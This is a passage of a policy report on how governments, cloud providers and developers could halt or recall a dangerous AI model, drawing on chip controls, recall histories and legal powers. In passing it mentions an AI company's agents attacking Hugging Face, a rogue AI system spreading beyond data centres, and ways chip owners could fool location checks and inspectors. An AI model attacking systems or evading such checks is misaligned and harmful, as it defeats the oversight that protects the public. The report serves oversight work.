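If a customer runs K3 on rented chips, the cloud company can stop the machines or suspend the account within minutes. Ansari says this method is already widely used.

Finding the right accounts takes longer. A cloud company that rents out whole machines knows how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much power and network capacity they take. Software trained on such records has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But the company has to distinguish K3 from a permitted model of similar size, and Ansari cites an assessment that nobody can yet verify workloads in such detail without seeing the customer's code or data. The company could ask every customer with enough chips to run K3 what they are running, or search rented disks for the recalled files, but a search would miss encrypted and modified copies.

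In the earlier guess about K3, 10% of its use ran on rented chips. If the cloud companies never acted, those customers would add 72 share-hours over 30 days. Closing their accounts after five days would reduce that to 12 share-hours, and closing them after one day would reduce it to 2.4.

Suspending a customer's whole account could also take down its website and payroll, so it is better to stop only the machines running the model. The customer may then move to another cloud company, perhaps in another country. Cloud companies cannot cut off developers that run models on their own chips.

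### Checking who the customers are

Identity checks (known as know-your-customer checks) establish who owns a customer, who runs it and what it wants the chips for. In a halt, the cloud company could use these records to contact the customer and make it harder for it to return under another name. Ansari expects such checks to be practical soon at individual cloud companies, but a customer can spread its work across several. K3 is harder to split this way because it needs its chips close together to run well, but 16 chips are a small order.

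*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) also considers comparing a customer's stated purpose with its line of business, but rates the effectiveness of this check as low. It might catch a bakery that rents a thousand chips, but probably not a software company that misuses sixteen.

US export rules already push some companies towards such checks. A January 2026 rule on selling H200 chips to China requires exporters to describe how the buyer will screen remote users, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Exporters must also list intended remote users in certain countries.

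### The remote-access rule of November 2026

For years, a Chinese company that couldn't import advanced American chips could legally rent them in a third country. The US government had maintained since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed that exception on 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that starts serving such companies later also needs a licence. Data centres that already serve them have until 17 February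 2027 to get one.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip power in US export rules. Linked data centres count as one. Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips each rate about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 of either chip. A Chinese company could run 47 copies of K3, at 16 chips each, without reaching the threshold.

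The rule gives data centres abroad a strong reason to learn who their largest customers are, which would help in a halt. It exempts systems that recommend products or posts, so data centres may also need to know roughly what those customers do. But the restrictions depend on where a customer is based and how much computing power it uses, so they would not help against an American company that refused to stop running K3.

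### Stopping a workload or a building

A data centre operator can end one job, disconnect a group of machines, or cut the power to a whole building. Ending a job takes seconds once the operator knows which machines are running the model. To cut the power, the operator only needs to know that the model is somewhere in the building. But if 16 of the building's 20,000 chips are running K3, the power cut also stops the other 19,984, and restarting everything may take hours.

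Electricity use is a poor guide to which building to search. Training BLOOM, an open-weight model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari. A copy of K3 running on 16 H200s would use at most about a seventh of that. Climate simulations and other heavy computing also use a lot of power. Ansari found no published false-alarm rates for detecting AI training this way.

An operator that runs its own models can monitor them much more closely. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI began requiring staff who receive an alert to pause the activity unless they identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports OpenAI's claim that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This procedure would be hard to copy at a company that rents out machines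 and cannot read what its customers' agents are doing.

### Chips that need permission to run

The think tank CNAS proposed in 2024 that advanced chips should work only with a valid licence. Ansari describes a design that would work roughly as follows.

1. The chip generates a random number, which prevents anyone from reusing an old licence.
2. A licensing authority signs a new licence for that number with its secret key.
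3. A circuit on the chip checks the signature and adds to the chip's usage allowance.
4. The allowance falls as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the circuit disables part of the chip.

Each chip would have thousands of these circuits, so an attacker could not restore the chip by defeating just one. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would take up only 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. In another design, an unlicensed chip slows to 1% of its normal speed, so an answer that usually takes 30 seconds would take 50 minutes.

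The authority would have to know which chips were running the dangerous model. Unless the chips could recognise the model, refusing them a licence would also stop everything else they were running. Each chip would keep working until its current allowance ran out, just as encrypted weights would stay usable until their permission expired.

Ansari cites an estimate that these chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to come into widespread use, or 5.5 to 8 years in all. Existing chips would keep working without a licence.

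### Thirty-five measures for a halt

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 measures that governments could use to stop dangerous AI work. It rates a measure's readiness as high if it faces no technological hurdles, medium if it needs significant effort, and low if nobody has a working prototype. The table counts these ratings, which the paper describes as preliminary.

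| Family | Example | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Inspecting data centres | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Chip manufacturing | Shutting down chip factories | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Monitoring of computing | Building limits into chips | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Other monitoring | Protecting whistleblowers | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Limiting the spread of models | Tying weights to particular chips | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Research | Tracking key researchers | 2 | 2 | 0 |

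The ratings cover technology only. Espionage and tracking researchers' whereabouts both score high, though many people would object to them.

Barnett and colleagues distinguish limits on training, on use and on later modification. In a recall, the dangerous model already exists, so limits on training new ones matter less. Use and modification are harder to police because they take far less computing power than training. The House chairs quoted an estimate of $4,400 for removing most of the safeguards from a Zhipu model. If all of that were spent renting chips at $3 an hour each, eight chips could do the work in about a week.

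Barnett and colleagues compare five plans for a halt, some of which have the same problem. One plan would stop production of new AI chips. Rival countries could verify this fairly easily because chip factories are large and few. The plan would slow the development of new models, but existing chips could still run every model already released. All five plans need substantial control over computing power, and most rely on measures that are far from ready.

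For emergencies, Barnett and colleagues suggest finding the machines that run a rogue AI system, for example by tracing internet addresses. Identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and online job sites could make it harder for the system to get more resources. Shutting it down would be technically fairly simple if it had stayed in data centres. They are unsure whether anyone could shut down a system that had spread to personal computers. They suggest studying options such as cutting off parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic pulses, which Vermeer's later RAND study found unreliable and dangerous.

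### What has changed since 2025

The table compares these ratings with the 2026 assessments by Ansari and by Avellar and Grunewald.

| Measure | 2025 rating | 2026 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | High | Ready, but expensive |
| Checking a chip's location remotely | Low | Possible within about a year |
| Recognising AI training from outside | High, as part of data centre monitoring | Ready if customers cooperate; not properly tested against evasion |
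| Proving what a chip has computed | Low | Still needs research |
| Off switches in chips | Low | Still needs research |

Location checks have advanced the most. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Nvidia is developing such a check for its Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers.

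The owner of a smuggled chip could delay its replies to obscure its location, use unusually fast private cables to make it seem closer to a server, or take over one of the servers. The check also works only while the chip is running and connected. *5G CATS* (2026) notes that existing methods report a chip's location but leave enforcement to others, and proposes a chip that could do both. In a halt, inspectors could use a chip's location to identify which building to visit, but they would still have to find out which model was running there.

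Inspectors can be deceived too. US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China and used dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers to fool inspectors. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald suggest also asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours.

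Congress may make some form of checking compulsory. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for exported advanced chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examined a version that would let the department choose periodic inspections instead of location signals. The chip industry's association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a group of chip bills that lawmakers want in the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

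### A worldwide off switch

In 2025, Barnett and Scher proposed a global "off switch" for AI, made up of technical, legal and institutional controls. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes how such controls might work. A coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility.

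Scher and colleagues want to prevent more capable AI while leaving current models in use. Governments could use the same monitoring to stop a model already released, but the 16-chip limit would be too high for K3. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100 but more memory, so someone could run K3 on 16 H200s outside a monitored facility. To cover such a setup, the limit would have to be lower or account for memory.

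Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, under the proposal, inspections could leak sensitive information, governments could misuse their new powers, and people would have to do without some beneficial AI.

### Objections to controlling chips

Checking what people run on their computers could become mass surveillance. Cloud companies can limit the intrusion by counting chip-hours without reading customers' data, and a regulator can exempt small users. But both measures make it harder to find a single copy of K3. Controlling a model that runs on laptops would require far more intrusion. Barnett and colleagues hope to leave consumer computers out of their scheme unless dangerous models have spread widely or need very little computing power.

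Governments could also use remote shutdown against political opponents or other countries. Some designers would require several governments to approve each chip licence. If every renewal had to be unanimous, any one government could shut down everybody's chips by refusing, and if a shutdown had to be unanimous, any one could prevent a halt. A majority vote would avoid both problems, but countries outside the majority might refuse to buy the chips. Ansari found no detailed design for sharing the power to shut down chips.

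An off switch is also a new target for hackers. Someone who stole the licensing key could keep banned chips running, and someone who blocked renewals could shut down a hospital's computers. Spreading authority across several keys and publishing the circuit designs for outside experts to examine would reduce the danger. But researchers have repeatedly broken a similar technology, Intel's SGX, which is designed to protect programs from a computer's owner.

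Hardware needs are falling as well. If the memory required for a given skill halved every year (an invented rate), a model as capable as K3 would fit in a laptop's 16 gigabytes in less than seven years. Chips with off switches might take 5.5 to 8 years to become common, so they could arrive too late to control models like K3. They would be more useful against the newest models, which usually need the most hardware. Controlling those models for even a few years would give defenders time to prepare.

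### Relying on a few cloud companies

Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell more than half of the world's cloud computing, so in a halt, a coordinator could reach the providers of a large share of rented chips by calling three companies. A warning sent to so few recipients would also be less likely to leak. All three companies have staff on duty at night and billing records for their customers.

The same concentration makes mistakes more harmful. On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted Signal, Snapchat, several British banks and many other services around the world. A badly drafted halt order to a large cloud company could do similar damage. It could also disable a customer's backup on the same company's machines, so hospitals and other critical services should keep a backup with a different provider or on their own computers.

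All three companies are American and must obey US orders, which gives foreign customers a further reason for concern. If those customers move to local providers, anyone coordinating a future cutoff will have to contact more companies. Criminals may move too, probably to whichever provider vets its customers least.

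## Completing a recall and ending it

Whoever orders operators to stop using a product must then find out how many complied, help people who relied on it, and decide when its use may resume. Regulators of cars, food and aircraft have long done this work. Some of their recalls were almost complete within days, while others left millions of dangerous products in use for years.

### Takata's airbags

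The Japanese manufacturer Takata sold carmakers airbags that could burst and throw metal fragments at drivers and passengers. According to Axios (2020), the US recall was the largest in the country's history and covered about 56 million airbags in 41.6 million vehicles.

Insurance Journal's *8 Million Cars Recalled for Air Bags; Only 6% Repaired* (2014) reported that by November 2014 carmakers had repaired about 6% of the vehicles they had recalled. Takata warned that extending regional recalls nationwide could lead to deaths by worsening a shortage of replacement parts. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2016), counted 11.4 million repaired airbags in October 2016. The total had reached 36 million by January 2020, but about 28% of the vehicles still needed repairs.

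Carmakers often did not know who owned the cars. Door-to-door visits in 2018 confirmed that their records were unreliable, according to NHTSA. One carmaker found that 30% of its owner information had changed within a year. At two others, 73% of address changes reflected a new owner. Maryland began a trial that put recall warnings in registration renewal notices.

More persistent outreach helped. According to an NHTSA progress report, carmakers repaired 7.2 million inflators in one year, 28% of all those repaired up to then, and the average completion rate rose by 30 percentage points. But 7.2 million is only about an eighth of the airbags recalled, so that average probably gives small recalls as much weight as large ones.

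A developer that registers everyone who downloads its model would soon have out-of-date records too, because engineers change jobs and companies merge. It could ask users to confirm their details every year. Cloud companies could copy Maryland by showing a halt notice whenever a customer logs in or renews a contract.

### Typical completion rates

NHTSA calculates a completion rate by dividing the number of vehicles that carmakers have repaired, or inspected and found sound, by the number recalled, excluding exported, stolen and scrapped vehicles. NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) examined 3,297 recalls from 2010 to 2022. By the fifth quarterly report after a repair became available, major carmakers had fixed about 61% of the vehicles. The table shows how the rate varied with vehicle age (in recalls from 2018 to 2022) and with the wait for a repair (in recalls from 2010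 to 2022).

| Type of recall | Completion rate |
|---|---|
| Oldest vehicle up to 3 years old | 84% |
| Oldest vehicle 4 to 9 years old | 63% |
| Oldest vehicle 10 or more years old | 34% |
| Repair available within 60 days | About 67% |
| Repair not available for a year | About 45% |

Owners of new cars return to dealers for warranty work, so dealers know how to reach them. Owners who hear of a danger months before anyone can repair it may lose interest. Other differences between recalls could explain part of these gaps, because NHTSA did not run an experiment. NHTSA also cannot verify the figures carmakers report.

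The success of a household goods recall depends mostly on whether customers have already taken the product home. Shops and warehouses can easily send back unsold stock. In 2017 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission put the overall correction rate at about 65%, but the rate for goods already in consumers' hands at about 6%.

Completion of an open-weight model recall could vary in much the same way, high among hosts and low among people running private copies. Like a ten-year-old car, a model that someone installed years ago and forgot would probably be less likely to be recalled successfully. If a safe replacement existed, offering it with the halt notice would probably help.

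NHTSA knows how many cars a recall covers because every car has an identification number, but a coordinator recalling a model may not know how many operators are running it. If the coordinator sends a halt notice to 1,000 operators and 900 confirm that they have stopped, the completion rate appears to be 90%. If another 3,000 operators never received the notice and kept running the model, the true rate is 900 / 4,000, or 22.5%.

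The coordinator can measure completion by the share of operators that have stopped or by the share of use that has stopped. If a host with 80% of a model's use stops and the other nine operators don't, completion is 10% by operators and 80% by use. The coordinator should publish both figures, along with its best estimate of how many operators it has not found.

### An aircraft recall that took three days

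On 30 October 2025, the nose of a JetBlue Airbus A320 dropped without any command from the pilots. Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data used by the flight controls. A software update had introduced the weakness, according to EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency.

Airbus (2025) alerted airlines on 28 November. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2025), issued the same day, gave airlines until the end of 29 November to reinstall an earlier version of the flight-control computer in each affected aircraft. After that, an unrepaired aircraft could fly only to reach a repair site, without passengers and at most three times. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent a matching order directly to every American owner and operator it knew of.

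According to Airbus, fewer than 100 of about 6,000 aircraft still needed the change by 1 December, so more than 98% were completed in three days.

Regulators knew who operated the aircraft and could forbid them to fly. The repair was also easy. According to ch-aviation, most newer aircraft needed the recent update undone, which took a few hours at most and could happen between flights. Some older aircraft needed new hardware. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that the order covered 2,007 US aircraft, but that only about 550 might need work, at three hours each.

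Airbus issued its alert 29 days after the JetBlue flight, so finding the cause took about ten times as long as the repairs.

A developer could halt a hosted model as quickly if the previous version was safe, as OpenAI showed when it returned to an older GPT-4o. For an open-weight model, a coordinator would have no list of operators and no power to make them stop running it. EASA's order also barred airlines from reinstalling the faulty version later. A halt notice needs a similar rule, because an engineer who restores a broken server from last month's backup could reinstall a recalled model without realising it.

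### Recalled formula on the shelves

The American company ByHeart recalled some of its infant formula on 8 November 2025 during an outbreak of infant botulism, a rare and dangerous illness. Three days later it extended the recall to all its formula. Over the following weeks, inspectors made more than 4,000 checks at shops and found recalled formula on sale at over 175 locations in 36 states, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA did not say whether it chose the shops at random, so these figures don't give a reliable national rate.

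Some retailers had not heard of the recall, and others were unsure which products it covered. FDA (2025) also describes shops that removed only some of the stock, kept receiving deliveries, or restocked cans that customers had returned. One shop was still selling the formula more than three weeks after the recall began.

Target sold recalled baby formula at a discount. The FDA called the company on 19 November to ask for a plan and then sent seven follow-up emails, but received no evidence that Target had corrected the problem, according to Claims Journal's *Target, Walmart Get FDA Warning for Selling Recalled Baby Formula* (2025). In December the FDA sent warning letters to Target, Walmart, Kroger and Albertsons. By then investigators had linked the formula to at least 51 cases, Yu and Benadjaoud (2025) reported in *FDA sends warning to major retailers including Target, Walmart*.

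A second outbreak linked to powdered formula followed in 2026, and the FDA wrote to the whole supply chain about its duties (Beach, 2026, *FDA letter reinforces responsibilities of infant formula supply chain*).

These retailers had little to gain from selling a few more cans of dangerous formula, so their failures look more like carelessness than defiance. AI hosts could make similar mistakes. A host might remove a model from its main menu but leave it available in one region, or a router might keep sending requests to the model because it is cheap. FDA inspectors found the formula by visiting the shops.

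### Showing that a model is off

A host or deployer can offer several kinds of evidence that it has stopped, and each has gaps.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signed confirmation | Who stopped which copies, and when | Copies the signer doesn't know about, and lies |
| Test queries | The public service no longer gives the model's answers | Private use, or use reserved for chosen customers |
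| Usage records | Requests and chip time fell to zero | Altered logs, and machines that keep none |
| Inspection | What is on the machines an inspector sees | Machines elsewhere |

A signed confirmation should name the model, its hash, every location where it ran and the time each copy stopped. It should also name a manager who is responsible if the statement is false. This requires little enough effort to ask of everyone. But an honest operator can still be wrong, as OpenAI was when it overlooked a version of its research model.

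For a test query, the coordinator sends prompts through an ordinary customer account. An error message is a good sign, but the host may be running the model under another name, so the coordinator should also compare the answers of the host's other models with those of the halted one. Suppose a faulty router still sends 1% of requests to the halted model and the tester can recognise every answer it gives. The chance of catching it with n queries is

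1 − 0.99ⁿ.

Ten queries would catch it about 10% of the time. It takes about 300 to reach 95%.

Usage records are harder to fake if several of them have to agree. The gateway logs each request, the data centre records how long its chips were busy, and the billing system records what customers were charged. An inspector could ask for the totals without seeing anyone's prompts, then compare them with a few customers' own bills. An insurer with one server has fewer records to compare, so someone may have to visit.

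The coordinator can't inspect every operator, but it could run test queries on all the large hosts every day and inspect a random sample of smaller operators more closely. If 5% of small operators were still running the model, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

### Why deletion is harder to prove

A stored copy of a model's weights leaves none of the traces that a running model does, such as answers, network traffic and electricity use. An operator can show an inspector an empty disk, but that doesn't prove there is no copy on another disk. Many companies also back up their data automatically, so a copy may survive even when the operator sincerely tries to delete them all.

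Computer scientists have devised a partial test of whether an operator has erased a model's weights from a disk, called a proof of secure erasure. An inspector sends the operator enough random data to fill the disk and then asks for it back. Random data can't be compressed, so a disk that holds all of it has no room left for the weights. For a two-terabyte disk on a one-gigabit-per-second connection, sending the data takes nearly four and a half hours each way. The inspector also has to make sure the operator isn't storing the random data somewhere else.

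Encrypted weights are easier to deal with, because destroying every copy of the key makes them unreadable. But developers then have to find every copy of the key, which is much smaller than the weights and even easier to hide.

A coordinator should therefore ask for proof that use has stopped and treat an operator's claim of deletion as a promise. The promise still has some value, because an operator that signed a statement saying it had searched its backups can't later claim it kept a copy by mistake.

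### When everyone needs the same substitute

In February 2022 Abbott recalled powdered infant formula made at its factory in Sturgis, Michigan, and stopped production there after reports of bacterial infections in babies. The factory made roughly a fifth of the formula sold in the United States, and Covid-19 had already disrupted supplies. Parents faced empty shelves for months, and some children who depended on special formulas ended up in hospital. In late April the FDA let Abbott release some of those formulas to patients with an urgent need. The factory reopened in June, but a flood soon closed it again until July.

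Investigators found dangerous bacteria in the factory, but the strains did not match those from the two sick infants for whom they had samples. The recall may still have been right, given what the FDA knew in February. It did a lot of harm because so much of the supply came from one place.

AI customers could face the same problem. In a made-up example, suppose one model handles 40% of all requests, three rivals handle 20% each, and each rival has enough spare machines to serve 25% more requests than usual. If the first model stops, each rival can take on another 5% of all requests. Together they absorb 15%, which leaves 25% of all requests unanswered. If all the displaced customers try the same rival, its demand triples and it may fail for its existing customers as well.

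The substitute may also have its own undiscovered flaw. A flaw that affected 20% of requests on Monday would affect more on Tuesday as users switched to the substitute, and attackers would have more reason to look for it.

Customers can reduce the crowding by choosing different substitutes in advance. They can also test them on real work, because a prompt written for one model may produce poor results with another. Hosts can reserve some capacity for critical services. Similarly, when replacement airbags were scarce, NHTSA ranked vehicles by risk, considering their age and exposure to heat and humidity, so that the most dangerous cars got parts first.

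### Services that cannot stop at once

A hospital that uses a model to draft letters can stop immediately, since its doctors can write the letters themselves. If a model monitors patients' readings for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, nurses have to take over the monitoring before anyone switches the model off. The hospital needs to know how many extra nurses that takes and whether they can work nights.

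EASA's allowance for flights without passengers is a good pattern for exceptions because it let an airline fly a plane to a repair site but capped the number of flights. An exception for the hospital could let the model keep monitoring current patients for 24 hours, but bar new patients, disconnect the model from the internet and require a nurse to check each alert. A copy that only hospital staff can reach may be safe enough for a day if the danger is what strangers can get the model to do, but it may be too dangerous to keep if the model itself is deceptive or is attacking other systems.

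The operator should apply for the exception before an emergency and show that it has a fallback. DigiCert had no list of critical customers when it had to revoke their certificates, and it delayed revocation for nearly everyone.

### Rehearsing a halt

CISA held two exercises in 2024 in which officials and companies worked through an imagined security incident involving AI. More than 50 specialists took part in the first. Like RAND's exercise on rogue AI agents, these were discussions in which no model was actually switched off, so they are good for finding out who would call whom but can't show how long a shutdown takes.

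A more useful drill would involve a harmless model that participants had really installed. The organisers could hide 50 copies of it among the participants' systems, including some that they had renamed, compressed or trained further. They would then send a signed notice without warning, perhaps on a Saturday night, and measure:

- how long each organisation took to acknowledge the notice and to stop its copies
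- how many of the 50 copies participants found, and how many unrelated models they stopped by mistake
- whether the substitute could handle the extra requests
- how long a correct restart took.

If participants found 45 of 50 copies within a day but missed four of the five that the organisers had trained further, they would know which part of their records to fix, which they could not learn from the overall rate of 90% alone.

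Netflix tests its systems with a program called Chaos Monkey, which switches off servers at random during working hours so that engineers have to design services that survive the loss. An AI host could run a similar test by withdrawing a live model for ten minutes at a quiet time to see which customers' fallbacks work. The customers would have to agree first, and the host should leave out hospitals until milder tests had succeeded.

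Drill messages need clear labels. Hawaii's false missile alert of 2018 began when an employee mistook a drill for a real attack.

### Grounding the 737 MAX and letting it fly again

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 after a faulty sensor caused its software to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA let the model keep flying but ordered pilots to follow a revised emergency procedure. On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, bringing the total deaths to 346.

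China grounded the aircraft the next day. EASA followed on 12 March and Canada early on 13 March, leaving the United States as the main holdout, according to FlightGlobal. The FAA grounded it later that day, after flight-tracking data and wreckage suggested a link between the crashes (FAA, 2020). Some of the FAA's own engineers had recommended grounding the aircraft sooner, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*.

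Regulators grounded the aircraft almost everywhere within three days without a joint decision, because each could ban it from its own airspace. A government can likewise order AI hosts on its territory to stop running a model, but users may be able to reach a host abroad.

Ending the grounding took far longer. Wings Magazine listed EASA's four conditions: investigators had to understand the crashes well enough, EASA had to approve Boeing's changes and make them compulsory, EASA had to finish its own wider review of the design, and pilots had to have adequate training.

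The FAA identified seven safety issues and spent more than 60,000 hours on the work. It assigned experts who had played no part in the original approval to check Boeing's changes. FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) also records tests with pilots from four airlines, audits of the software and a period for public comment. After the first crash, the FAA had relied on pilots to carry out an emergency procedure quickly if a failure occurred. One of its requirements now was that safe flight must not depend on how quickly they did so.

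EASA conducted its own review of the Boeing 737 MAX rather than simply accepting the FAA's conclusions. EASA says about 20 of its experts worked on the aircraft for some 20 months. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) says the review went beyond the software blamed for the crashes and found that damaged wiring could also push the nose down. Boeing had to separate the wires before the aircraft could return to service.

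The FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020, and EASA let the aircraft return in January 2021. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. After a regulator's approval, airlines still had to install the changes, test the sensors on each aircraft and train their pilots. EASA also required each aircraft to make a flight without passengers before it returned to service.

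### Conditions for lifting a halt

The same approach suggests conditions for restarting an AI model after a halt. The developer should supply evidence for each condition, but someone else should certify the safety findings, because the developer loses money every day the model is off.

| Condition | Evidence | Who certifies it |
|---|---|---|
| The cause is understood | Outside testers can reproduce the problem and explain it | An independent laboratory |
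| The repair works | The model passes harder and more varied tests than those it failed | A laboratory that did not approve the original release |
| Related models are safe | The same tests on derivatives and similar models | The same laboratory |
| The old version stays off | Hosts' confirmations, hashes and random checks | The coordinator |
| Critical users are ready | Working fallbacks and current contact details | Each deployer, with spot checks |
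| Someone can stop it again | Monitoring, a review date and a tested shutdown | Whoever called the halt |

Whoever called the halt should then decide whether to lift it, and publish the reasons for the decision. If the first two laboratories to repeat the original test find no danger, the halt was probably a false alarm and should end without waiting for the rest of the table.

The repair should not depend on thousands of deployers reacting correctly. Telling them to add a filter would resemble the FAA's first response to the 737 MAX, which relied on pilots to follow the right procedure. If the developer publishes a repaired version of an open-weight model, the old weights should remain under recall.

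Sometimes the danger is a skill the model has learned, so there is nothing to repair. The halt could then end once the world has changed enough to make that skill less dangerous, for instance after software companies have fixed the flaws the model could find. The coordinator could also let only approved users use the model, or make the halt permanent.

Restoring the model in stages would catch some of the problems that tests miss. Suppose the repaired model still does something dangerous once in every 100,000 requests, and the service normally handles 10 million requests a day. If the host starts with 1% of requests, it has a 63% chance of catching the problem on the first day and a 95% chance within three days, assuming that monitoring detects the behaviour when it occurs. At full scale, the behaviour would occur about 100 times on the first day.

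Few developers would wait 20 months to bring back a model, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and many models are out of date within a year. A developer facing a long review would probably abandon the halted model and release a successor. The conditions should therefore also apply to any successor built from the halted model or trained in a similar way, or the developer could avoid them by changing the name.

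## Legal powers to order a halt

A halt notice from a developer or research institute is only a request, and some operators will stop only if the law requires it. Most existing powers to stop an AI model come from laws written for other purposes. In June 2026, for example, the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### The letter of June 2026

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has fairly regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. These letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation normally required for a new regulation, and the government does not publish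 them. Wilfully exporting without a required licence can bring a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

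The military intelligence ground does not fit the order well, because the regulation concerns a short list of countries and the letter barred nationals of every foreign country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. The emerging technology ground is broader, but the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology.

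The main dispute is over whether using a model remotely counts as an export. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But Fable 5's users receive only its answers, not its weights or code. The department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that the department does not already have that power.

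The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of Fable 5's answers, so giving access amounts to giving away the technology. But skilled programmers can also take ordinary software apart to work out how it was written, and the rules on releases to foreign nationals still do not cover software in the form that computers run. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, also considers the argument that a single answer might be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a hacking tool. This could justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate.

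Rozenshtein found the order's legal basis plausible. Going by the wording of the rules, the case against it looks stronger, but no court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government had exceeded its powers under several laws (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a lawyer at the firm says the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Any future challenge will be harder because Congress exempted export controls from the usual law on court review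 of agencies' decisions.

Export law would be a poor basis for recalling a class of models. Each letter binds one company, and Americans may keep using the model. The rules also exempt technology its owner has already published, which would probably include most open-weight models. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead publish a control covering every model above a technical threshold. That would reach several developers at once, but Americans could still use the models, and published technology would still be exempt.

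The government can also ask developers to hold back a model. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the executive order of 2 June 2026 rules out mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that the president could not have imposed licensing without a basis in statute. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* contends that the unpublished framework that followed is voluntary in name only. A developer that delays a release at an official's request has no order to appeal.

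### Two bills from July 2026

Members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced two bills in July that would create powers specifically for stopping AI models. The table compares the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) with the original version of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Who may order a halt | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | Secretary of Commerce |
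| Required finding | A "covered incident" has occurred | The model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Who must obey | The company at issue | The developer, its affiliates, and anyone who knowingly acts with them |
| How long it lasts | No stated limit | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
| First appeal | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours | Hearing, if requested within 10 days |
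| Does an appeal suspend the order? | No | No |
| Maximum penalty for disobeying | $20 million a day | $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison if wilful |

Neither bill would let the government address one order to everyone who runs a dangerous class of models.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

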